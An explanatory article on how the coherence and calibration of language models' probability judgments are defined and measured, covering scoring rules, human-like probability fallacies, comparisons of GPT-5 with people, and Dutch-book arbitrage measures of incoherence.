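# Coherence and calibration of the probabilities language models give

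## What coherence and calibration mean for a language model

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People ask these programs for probabilities, such as the chance of rain tomorrow, of a recession next year, or of a particular illness given a list of symptoms. They also ask how likely it is that an answer the model has just given is right. All these probabilities can be tested for coherence and calibration. They are coherent if the probabilities for related events follow the rules of probability theory. A model that gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of a dry day is incoherent whether or not it rains, because the two should add up to 100%. A model is calibrated if its claims turn out true about as often as its probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the claims it rates at 70% are true.

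Before applying either test, we have to choose which number to treat as "the model's probability". There are three candidates, and they often differ because of how models work and how developers train them.

### How a model comes to have probabilities

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model's last layer computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, the program draws a token, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

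$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls the draw. With $f_i$ for the logit of token $i$,

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(f_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j/T)}$$

At $T=1$, the program samples tokens with the probabilities that the model learned. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and at zero the program picks it every time ("greedy" decoding). Lowering the temperature can therefore turn a small difference in probability into a large one. Suppose "Heads" has probability 55% and "Tails" 45%. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "Heads" rises to 60%, at 0.1 to 88%, and at zero to 100%. *Heads or Tails* (2025), which examines when a language model can behave like a coin, describes this case, in which greedy decoding from a nearly fair distribution yields "Heads" on every toss.

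Developers first train a base model to predict text by showing it an enormous body of writing and adjusting its weights so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. An ideal base model would reproduce the frequencies of its training text exactly. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns by the same method from a smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers build a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, then train the language model to give answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check replaces human judgment. It compares the answer with a known solution and gives one point for a match and zero otherwise. Developers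 use this method mainly for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this scheme rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, and gives an honest "I don't know" the same zero as an error.

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that a reward attaches to one output at a time, not to a distribution over outputs, so a model gets the most reward by putting all the probability on the best response. After training with such rewards, there is no particular reason for a token's probability to match any frequency, and calibration does often get worse after RLHF.

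### Token probability, sampled frequency, stated probability

Token probability is the probability the model assigns internally to the next piece of text. Sampled frequency is how often an answer appears when someone runs the same prompt many times. Stated probability is the figure the model writes in its answer.

A model's token probability, sampled frequency and stated probability can differ without any of them necessarily being a mistake. Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to make this point; the figures here are invented. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model is asked how the next toss will fall, the token probability of "Heads" might be 0.85, partly because "Heads" is the better guess and partly because models lean towards the word anyway. At temperature zero, the model answers "Heads" 100 times out of 100. Asked for the chance of heads, the same model may well write "60%".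 Calling heads every time is right on 60% of tosses, whereas calling heads on a random 60% of tosses and tails on the rest is right on only 52% ($0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4$). A model trained to be right should therefore always answer "Heads", and its sampled frequency then shows only which side is likelier.

Measurements also show this gap. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models to output 1 with a given probability and 0 otherwise. They tested 101 probabilities from 0 to 1 and ran each prompt 100 times. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, could judge fairly reliably whether a batch of computer-generated coin flips fitted a given probability, but its own flips missed the requested probability by about 25 percentage points on average. Rewording the prompt to mention the probability of both outcomes cut the error to about 12 points, which is still large.

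When a model gives a one-token answer at temperature 1 without reasoning first, the answer's frequency across samples estimates its token probability. Researchers use this estimate when a provider hides the token probabilities. The estimate no longer holds if the model reasons before answering. Once it has written three paragraphs that conclude in favour of "Heads", the token probability of "Heads" is conditional on those paragraphs and will be close to one. Damani and colleagues found this inflation when they measured a reasoning model's confidence from the probabilities of its answer tokens, because the model had usually settled on its answer before it reached them.

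Token probabilities are also hard to interpret because a model can split the probability of one meaning across several wordings. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a clinical example in which a model assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". The two phrases mean the same thing, so the meaning gets 0.60. Rewording the prompt can change the split to 0.20 and 0.40, which changes the most probable phrase but not the total. Multiple-choice questions avoid some of this problem because the answer is a single letter, but models favour certain positions in a list. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reads the probabilities of the letters directly, and it asks each question several times with the options rotated because of this position bias.

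Another problem is that an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They held each answer fixed and measured its token probability, averaged over the answer's tokens, in different contexts. The mean was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, along with a request for confidence. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and question set, the change of context reversed whether token probability or stated probability was better calibrated. Any claim that one is better calibrated therefore needs to specify the prompt.

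Stated probabilities are easier to collect than token probabilities, and they are what users see. But they are generated text, so a model asked the same question twice can give two different figures. As *ConfTuner* (2025) points out, the "80" in "Confidence: 80%" is a token with its own probability, and the model could have generated "75" or "90" instead. Stated probabilities can also differ greatly from the token probability for the same answer. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of small models, stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher on average.

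Wagner and Abend argue that the probability a model states should count, rather than its token probabilities, because only the stated one is meant to describe the world. On their view, much of the overconfidence researchers report in token probabilities is a category error, since those probabilities were never meant to equal the chance of being right. They seem right about purpose, but they concede that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated. Dixon tested two models on text about financial conditions and got better results from phrase probabilities than from stated ones, though only after grouping phrases by meaning and fitting a correction against known answers. A stated probability also may not reveal a belief inside the model. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) treats coherence as a property of a model's responses and leaves open whether "true" beliefs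 lie behind them, and the evidence supports little more than that.

### Coherence

Probability theory rests on three axioms. No probability is negative. The probability that something or other happens is 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their probabilities. The familiar rules follow from these and from the definition of conditional probability:

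- $P(\text{not }A)=1-P(A)$
- $P(A\text{ and }B)\le P(A)$
- $P(A\text{ or }B)=P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)$
- $P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)$, where $P(B\mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ given that $A$ happens

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution over all the possible outcomes reproduces every number in the set. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that this is equivalent to no bettor being able to guarantee a profit at the odds those probabilities imply. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 60%, wind 70%, and rain and wind together 20%. These figures are incoherent because they make the probability of rain or wind 110%, but a check that looks only at pairs would miss this, since any two of them are coherent.

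Language models have many opportunities to give incoherent probabilities because users ask related questions in different sessions, and nothing forces the answers to be consistent. The probabilities within each answer can sum to 1 while the answers to two related questions contradict each other. Coherence is easy to test because it doesn't require knowing outcomes, so a researcher can check forecasts about 2050 now.

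How bad is a given violation? Percentage points are a poor scale at the extremes. A direct answer of 2% where the model's other answers imply 1% is a factor of two, and for an insurer that is a large error, yet it counts as a single point. Some studies therefore measure in log-odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2 and 10% about −2.2. Potash (2026) uses this scale in *Latent Coherence* and notes that a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%, roughly 0.7 in log-odds. Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points, while near 90% it is less than one. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so anyone using them has to decide how to handle models that give those answers. Potash treats answers below 1% as 1% and answers above 99% as 99%.

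### Calibration and how to score it

A model is calibrated if, among all the claims to which it gives probability $p$, a share $p$ turn out true. Calibration is a property of a collection of claims, so a single forecast of 70% cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. Testing for it requires known outcomes, preferably many.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence. For each bin $B_m$, take the gap between the share of answers that were right, $\operatorname{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\operatorname{conf}(B_m)$. Then average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

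$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\operatorname{acc}(B_m)-\operatorname{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions with 90% confidence and gets seven right, then answers ten more with 60% confidence and gets six right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the 90% bin and 0 in the 60% bin, so the ECE is $\tfrac{10}{20}\times0.20+\tfrac{10}{20}\times0=0.10$. ECE can be much higher. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, answered 15.7% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.497 using token probabilities as confidence and 0.783 using its stated confidence.

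ECE depends on how answers are grouped into bins. For example, a model might get nine of ten answers right at 71% confidence and six of ten right at 79%. If the bins are ten points wide, all twenty answers share a bin, the two 19-point errors cancel, and the ECE is zero. ECE is also easy to game. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) observes that a model can drive its ECE towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Such a model is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

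The Brier score deals with this. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if not:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The twenty answers above score 0.245. A flat 65% on all of them scores 0.2275. Had the model said 70% for the ten questions of which it got seven right and 60% for the others, it would have scored 0.225, the best of the three. ECE is zero for both the flat forecast and the better one, and only the Brier score separates them. (For questions with several options some authors add up the squared errors over all options, so that the score runs from 0 to 2, and such figures are not comparable with the ones here.)

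The Brier score is an example of a proper scoring rule, a score that a forecaster optimises in expectation by reporting the probability it believes. In symbols, where $S(q,y)$ is the penalty for reporting $q$ when the outcome is $y$, and $p$ is the true probability that $y=1$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[S(p,y)]\le \mathbb{E}\,[S(q,y)]\quad\text{for every } q$$

For the Brier score, the expected penalty is $p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$, which rearranges to $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$. The second term doesn't depend on $q$ and the first is smallest at $q=p$, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Under absolute error, $|q-y|$, a forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely instead gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting 100%.

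Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, $-\ln q$ when the event happens and $-\ln(1-q)$ when it does not, which grows without limit as a forecaster becomes certain of something false. Training a base model to predict text minimises this score, so it directly encourages honest probabilities, though only for tokens. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward depends on whether the answer is right and does not include a probability.

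Papers on this topic also often report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC measures only ranking, so halving every confidence a model states changes its calibration but not its AUROC.

Developers rarely report how well calibrated their models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

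### Passing one test and failing the other

A forecaster can be coherent and still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar imagine one who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster's answers are absurd, but they stay consistent with one another however many questions one asks. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, give the milder example of a person who assigns a fair coin a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails, which is coherent but incorrect.

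A calibrated forecaster can still be incoherent. Suppose that on each of twenty days a model gives the probability that it will rain and the probability that it will stay dry. On ten days it gives 60% for both. On the other ten it gives 60% for rain and 20% for dry, and it rains on eight of them. The model has given a probability of 60% thirty times. Ten of the twenty 60% predictions from the first set of days are correct, because each day is either wet or dry, and eight of the ten from the second set are correct, which makes eighteen out of thirty, or 60%. Two of its ten predictions at 20% are also correct, so calibration is perfect and the ECE is zero. Yet the two probabilities for each day, which should add up to 100%, add up to 120% on half the days and 80% on the other half. This is possible because calibration is measured by pooling predictions about different cases, where errors can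 offset each other, while coherence depends on whether predictions about the same case are consistent.

Probabilities that exactly match the true frequencies are coherent, because true frequencies obey the axioms. Coherent probabilities can still differ from the true frequencies, as the 60/40 coin shows, but coherence does have a weaker link to accuracy. Zhu and Griffiths draw on a 2010 proof by Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever the outcome. Incoherence therefore means that better probabilities were available, even before any outcome is known. For example, the model that gives 60% for rain and 60% for dry makes squared errors that sum to 0.52 whichever happens. With 50% for each, the sum would have been 0.50 in either case.

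Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is different from both coherence and calibration, and it can improve while calibration gets worse. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) reports an example. Laya, a small text classifier, sorted 1,000 user requests into 60 kinds, first directly and then through 18 broad categories, multiplying the probability of each category by the probability of each kind within it. A coherent system would give the same probabilities both ways. Going through the categories raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 percentage points but worsened its calibration, raising the ECE from 0.046 to 0.124. That method suits someone who only wants the requests sorted, but someone who uses the classifier's confidence to decide which cases to pass to a human has reason to hesitate.

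## Probability errors in people and models

Psychologists tested people's probabilities for coherence decades before anyone tested a language model's. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who is single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. They asked people whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable, but in some versions of the experiment more than 80% of people ranked it higher. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The reverse mistake, giving "A or B" a lower probability than one of the two, is the disjunction fallacy.

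People do commit the conjunction fallacy, but less often than the famous figure from the Linda problem suggests. Tversky and Kahneman designed that problem to produce the error, and most conjunctions don't produce it. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reviews later experiments in which the rate fell to between 10% and 50% when people placed bets, and to between 20% and 40% when they estimated how many women in a group fitted each description.

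The Linda problem is also a weak test for language models because they have probably read it many times. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports a test of Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for each option. In both an original and an edited version of the problem, one option gave a person an occupation and the other added membership of an activist group. Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times and the edited version wrongly all 500 times. Each set of 500 repeats a single question, so these aren't general error rates. Still, a model that applied the conjunction rule would not have gone from 500 correct answers to none because of an edit. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) instead makes the problem trivial by including Linda's feminist activism in her description. It presents the answer of o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, as an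 example of "context corruption", in which the familiar puzzle interferes with the one in the prompt.

### Sums that should equal zero

A better test uses everyday events and several questions about each pair. The researcher asks separately for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B", "A or B", "A but not B" and "B but not A", then combines the answers into sums, called probabilistic identities, that equal zero for any coherent forecaster. Two of them are:

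$$Z_1=P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

$$Z_3=P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

$Z_1$ is the addition rule rearranged. $Z_3$ is zero because "A or B" comes true exactly when either A happens or B happens without A.

$Z_1$ averages close to zero when computed from people's answers, while $Z_3$ averages clearly above zero. The deviation depends on how many more terms are added than subtracted. $Z_1$ has two positive and two negative terms. $Z_3$ has one more positive term than negative, and other identities with a surplus of one deviate by about as much. The deviation is about twice as large when the surplus is two, as in $P(A\text{ and }B)+P(A\text{ and not }B)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)$.

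Costello and Watts use this pattern to argue against the view, associated with Tversky and Kahneman, that people judge probabilities by rules of thumb. Each of the four judgments in $Z_1$ is biased on its own. If the biases came from unrelated rules of thumb, we would not expect them to cancel in exactly the combination that probability theory requires. The cancellation is hard to attribute to chance, although later work found small, predictable deviations in $Z_1$ for particular pairs of events.

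### The same pattern in the models of 2024

Zhu and Griffiths gave this test to four models current in early 2024: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, and the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. They wrote 24 pairs of events, 12 about the weather and 12 mostly about politics and the economy. One prompt asked for the probability of a given kind of weather on a randomly selected day in England in 2025, and another asked whether Greece would have left the European Union by that year. The models were told to reply with only a number, so they could not reason in writing first. Zhu and Griffiths ran each prompt at temperatures of 0 and 1, repeating it five times at 1.

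In all four models, the deviations grew with the surplus of positive terms, as they do in people. The larger model in each family deviated less than the smaller one, but none was fully coherent. In the first version of the paper, Zhu and Griffiths also report that raising the temperature made the answers slightly more incoherent.

The models' repeated answers also resembled people's. When a model's answers to a prompt averaged near 50%, they varied a lot from run to run, and when they averaged near 0% or 100% they varied little, so a plot of variance against mean is shaped like an upside-down U. Some of this is unavoidable because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Answers that average 2% have little room to vary, whatever produces them. Five repeats is also a small sample for estimating a variance.

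### Noise or caution?

The two leading explanations of why errors depend on the number of plus and minus signs both assume that people have coherent underlying probabilities and estimate them by recalling or imagining cases.

Costello and Watts call their explanation probability theory plus noise. To judge the chance of rain, a person goes through remembered days and counts the rainy ones, but misreads each day with a small probability $d$, taking rain for dry or dry for rain. If rain is rare, there are more dry days to misread than rainy ones, so the mistakes push the estimate up. If rain is common, they push it down. For an event with underlying probability $P$, the mean judgment is

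$$(1-2d)\,P+d$$

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, get the same pull towards 50% without any misreading. Their person considers only a few cases, $N$, and is sensibly cautious about a small sample. Someone who has watched one throw at a fairground coconut stall, and saw it knock a coconut down, shouldn't conclude that every throw succeeds. So the person combines the sample with a prior, which is an assumption held in advance about which probabilities are likely. The prior in the model is a symmetric Beta distribution, and it has the same effect as adding $\beta$ imaginary successes and $\beta$ imaginary failures to the sample. With $\beta=1$, one success in one throw gives an estimate of two thirds instead of 100%. The mean judgment is

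$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,P+\frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

This is the noise formula again, with $d=\beta/(N+2\beta)$.

With $N=8$ and $\beta=1$, the mean judgment is $0.8P+0.1$. If the underlying probability of A is 0.4 and that of "B but not A" is 0.3, then that of "A or B" is 0.7. The mean judgments are 0.42, 0.34 and 0.66, so $Z_3=0.42+0.34-0.66=0.10$. The underlying probabilities cancel, leaving 0.1 for each positive term minus 0.1 for each negative term. $Z_1$ is therefore 0, $Z_3$ is 0.1, and an identity with two more positive terms than negative ones gives 0.2. A person who misreads one memory in ten would produce the same figures.

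The two explanations differ on whether the person is doing anything wrong. In the noise model, the incoherence comes from faulty memory, whereas in the Bayesian Sampler it is a side effect of making better estimates. Someone who draws a few new cases for each question will rarely be coherent anyway, and adding the imaginary cases brings the estimates closer to the truth on average, provided the prior is roughly right.

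Both models can also explain the conjunction fallacy. Suppose a person's underlying probabilities are 5% that Linda is a bank teller and 4% that she is a feminist bank teller. With the numbers above, the mean judgments are 14.0% and 13.2%, close enough that chance will often put individual judgments in the wrong order, though in the simplest noise model this can't happen more than half the time. To explain higher rates, both models need the further assumption that conjunctions are harder to judge and so involve more noise or fewer samples. With four samples instead of eight, the mean judgment for the feminist bank teller rises to about 19%, well above the 14% for the bank teller. But Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality*, argue that the noise model doesn't fit more recent experiments on the fallacy.

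### What the 2024 results can and can't settle

Zhu and Griffiths think the Bayesian Sampler suits language models better than the noise model does. They conjecture that a network trained to predict text can be seen as implicitly doing Bayesian inference. In this view, the prompt is evidence about an event's underlying probability, and the model's answer reflects an average of the possible values of that probability, weighted by how plausible each is given the prompt. The mathematics assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations doesn't matter. Word order does matter in text, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the assumption may not strictly hold for tokens.

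They also concede that their data do not distinguish between the two models. The models make the same average predictions for single events, for "and" and for "or", but differ over conditional probabilities, which Zhu and Griffiths did not ask about. Suppose it rains on 40% of days and thunders on 10%, and every thundery day is rainy. The chance of thunder and rain together is then 10%, whether we multiply the chance of rain by the chance of thunder given rain ($0.4\times0.25$) or the chance of thunder by the chance of rain given thunder ($0.1\times1$). In the noise model with $d=0.1$, both products of the mean judgments are 0.114. In the Bayesian Sampler with $N=8$ and $\beta=1$, the first product is 0.126 and the second is 0.162. Zhu and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on people, with pairs such as "icy" and "frosty", and report that the Bayesian Sampler fitted the average judgments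 better.

A more basic difficulty, which Zhu and Griffiths point out, is that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question produces a similar pattern: zero for $Z_1$, 0.5 for $Z_3$, and 1 for identities with a surplus of two. They reply that neither people nor models give the same answer every time. This rules out a constant 50%, but not a forecaster who answers 50% only some of the time. A model that says 50% on a random fifth of occasions, and otherwise gives the correct probability, has mean judgments of 0.42, 0.34 and 0.66 in the example above. Its averages would not distinguish it from a Bayesian Sampler.

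The repeated answers are more useful here. A model in which the answerer sometimes says 50% predicts the most variation for events near 0% and 100%, where a switch to 50% makes the biggest difference. Zhu and Griffiths found the opposite, an upside-down U with the most variation near 50%. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this pattern. With eight samples and $\beta=1$, the standard deviation of its judgments is about 14 percentage points for an event with a probability of 50% and 8 points for one of 10%. The noise model predicts an upside-down U only if the person reads a random sample of memories. In Costello and Watts's original version, the person counts every memory and the variance is the same for all events.

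### Do newer models make the same mistakes?

Zhu and Griffiths concluded that the human-like pattern was probably inherent in models that generate text by predicting the next token. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, still generates text this way, so it is a suitable model for testing their conclusion.

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans from an earlier study, conducted shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person had answered 78 questions about whether Donald Trump or Joe Biden would win particular states, alone and in combination. The researchers ran GPT-5 through the same questions once for each participant, with a prompt that gave the participant's age, gender, education and home state and told the model to answer as if the result were unknown. This produced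 43,134 probabilities.

They counted a conjunction fallacy whenever the probability given to "A and B" exceeded that of at least one of A and B, and a double fallacy when it exceeded both. They scored disjunctions in the corresponding way. They also checked complementarity, which requires the probabilities of all possible outcomes to add up to 1. One state has two outcomes, a Trump win and a Biden win, and a pair of states has four.

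| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction judgments with a fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of these that were double | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Disjunction judgments with a fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of these that were double | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average error in the sum for one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average error in the sum for two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |

The last row is the most relevant to the 2024 results. If GPT-5 pulled its answers towards 50% as strongly as in the worked example, its four probabilities for a pair of states would add up to about 1.2, an error of about 0.2. Its actual average error was 0.001, so the pull had practically disappeared. People's average error was larger than the 1.0 they would have got by answering 50% to everything.

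GPT-5 had low fallacy rates without giving bland answers. It put Trump 82 points ahead of Biden in Missouri and Biden 39 points ahead in Michigan. Knowledge of the actual result doesn't seem to explain the low rates, because they fell further, to 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions, in another 100 runs about the 2028 election with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates.

Among people, the tendency to commit conjunction fallacies was unrelated to the tendency to commit disjunction fallacies (a correlation of 0.03), whereas across the GPT-5 runs the two were strongly correlated (0.97). Imannezhad and colleagues compare GPT-5's pattern with an early "quantum" model of judgment, which uses the mathematics of quantum theory to describe how considering one event changes the judgment of the next. In that model, single fallacies can occur but double ones cannot, and the two kinds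 of error are linked. They add that GPT-5's correlation might be a by-product of its very low fallacy scores.

A simpler explanation, that the model's answers follow the addition rule, would also be enough. Suppose GPT-5 gives A 10%, B 80% and "A and B" 12%, which is a conjunction fallacy of two points. If its answer for "A or B" follows the rule, it will be $10+80-12=78\%$, which is a disjunction fallacy of two points. Whenever $Z_1$ is zero, every conjunction fallacy comes with a disjunction fallacy of the same size. The nearly equal rates of the two fallacies in the table fit this account, though Imannezhad and colleagues did not report $Z_1$.

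The two studies differ in ways that favour GPT-5, so its better results may not be due to the model alone. Zhu and Griffiths asked for each probability separately and wanted only a number. Imannezhad and colleagues left GPT-5's reasoning at its default setting and kept its seven most recent questions and answers in the prompt, to imitate human short-term memory. The six questions about single states came first, so when GPT-5 judged Biden's chances in Ohio, its figure for Trump there might still have been in the prompt, and it would only have had to subtract. Imannezhad and colleagues expect the memory window to matter little, but they did not vary it. The human participants also answered those six questions in one block, and they still made large errors.

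On this evidence, GPT-5 makes far fewer mistakes than people do, and it almost never makes the large double errors that people often make. It still broke the conjunction rule in nearly one in five judgments, but that count treats an excess of one point the same as an excess of thirty. The betting measures in the next section avoid this weakness. It is still unknown whether GPT-5 would have done as well if each question had been asked in a separate conversation.

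Newer models also differ from people on judgments that can't break a rule of probability. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProbCOPA, a dataset of 210 everyday inferences. For example, raters judged how likely it was that the crops perished, or that the water became contaminated, given that a drought occurred in the region. Between 25 and 30 people rated each inference from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each one 30 times.

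People used the whole scale, with peaks at the bottom, middle and top. The models rarely gave ratings near the middle, though GPT-5 did so more often than the others. Models and people largely agreed about inferences that people found very likely or very unlikely, but disagreed about those in between. People rated the uncertain cases consistently, so arbitrary ratings don't explain the disagreement. When a new group rated 30 of the inferences, its average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the first group. On the same 30 inferences, raising the reasoning setting from low to high never changed a model's median rating significantly. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, found a similar pattern in an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, whose ratings of "if A, then B" statements mostly fell near the top or bottom of the scale.

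Kamath and colleagues also found that the models' ratings varied much less than people's. Gemini 3 varied less on every one of the 210 inferences. Raising the temperature did not close the gap, and some models began to produce endless random text before they reached human levels of variation. This matters to anyone who wants to use a model in place of a group of survey respondents. But the study compared 30 answers from one model with single answers from about 30 people, and one person who rated the same inference 30 times might also vary little, so the result is weaker evidence about how a single mind judges probability.

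The shortage of middling answers is harder to reconcile with the older results. Noise and the Bayesian Sampler both pull judgments towards 50%, while the models in ProbCOPA tend to answer further from 50% than people do. The identities can't be calculated from ProbCOPA because it has no "and" or "or" questions, but a shift away from 50% would reverse their sign. For example, a model that turned 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 into 0.38, 0.26 and 0.74 would have a $Z_3$ of −0.10, where the Bayesian Sampler has +0.10.

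## Measuring incoherence by guaranteed betting losses

Betting can measure the size of an incoherence, which a count of fallacies can't. Suppose a model had to buy and sell bets at its stated probabilities. If those probabilities contradict each other, a bettor can combine bets to guarantee a profit, and a worse contradiction gives a larger profit.

### De Finetti's theorem

A one-dollar bet on an event with a stated probability of 60% costs 60 cents and pays one dollar if the event happens. The bettor can also sell this bet, collecting 60 cents and paying one dollar if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that makes the bettor money in every possible outcome. The probabilities stated for a finite list of events are coherent exactly when there is no Dutch book against them. This result is de Finetti's theorem, which Andrews (2026) sets out in *Revealed Rationality*.

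The incoherent forecast from the first section put rain at 60%, wind at 70%, and rain and wind together at 20%. The bettor sells a one-dollar bet on rain and another on wind, and buys one on both together, which brings in 60 + 70 − 20 = 110 cents. If only rain or only wind comes, the bettor pays out one dollar. If both come, the bettor pays out two dollars and gets one back. If neither comes, the bettor pays nothing. The bettor therefore makes at least 10 cents in every case.

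If the stated probabilities come from a probability distribution, every set of bets has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no set can make money in every outcome. To prove the converse, we can represent a forecast as a point whose coordinates are its probabilities. Each outcome is also a point, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that doesn't. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the outcome points, so they fill a shape with those points as its corners. A flat surface always fits between this shape and a forecast outside it, and the direction at right angles to the surface gives the stakes of a Dutch book.

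The same picture shows why incoherence reduces accuracy. A forecast's total squared error is its squared distance from the corner for the actual outcome. A forecast of 60% for an event and 60% for its negation is the point (0.6, 0.6). The nearest coherent forecast is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.02, which equals the improvement from 0.52 to 0.50 in the first section. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) slightly extends an older theorem to give the general rule that moving to the nearest coherent forecast lowers the total squared error by at least the squared distance moved, in every possible outcome.

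The guarantee applies to the total error, not to the error on each answer. If the event happens, moving to 50% raises the squared error on the event from 0.16 to 0.25 and lowers the squared error on the negation from 0.36 to 0.25. Someone who had asked only about the event would have received a more accurate answer from the incoherent model.

### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar turn the theorem into a number, the arbitrage profit. A bettor who doubles every stake doubles the profit, so they cap the total stake at one unit and look for the best set of bets within that limit:

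$$\ell_\infty(p)=\max_{|b_1|+\dots+|b_n|\le 1}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, and $b_i$ is the stake on it, which is negative for a sale. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if not. The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome $j$, the minimum is the profit in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee by choosing the stakes. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly as long as the list of outcomes isn't too long.

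The arbitrage profit has a second meaning that needs no bettor. It is also the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent forecast, where distance means the largest change to any single answer:

$$\ell_\infty(p)=\min_{\pi}\ \max_{i}\ \bigl|(M\pi)_i-p_i\bigr|$$

In this formula $\pi$ is a probability distribution over the outcomes and $(M\pi)_i$ is the probability it gives to event $i$. An arbitrage profit of 0.05 therefore means that no coherent forecast comes within 5 percentage points of all the model's answers. (The equivalence is not new. Dragonevskiy traces it to work by Schervish and colleagues in 2002 and De Bona and Finger in 2015.)

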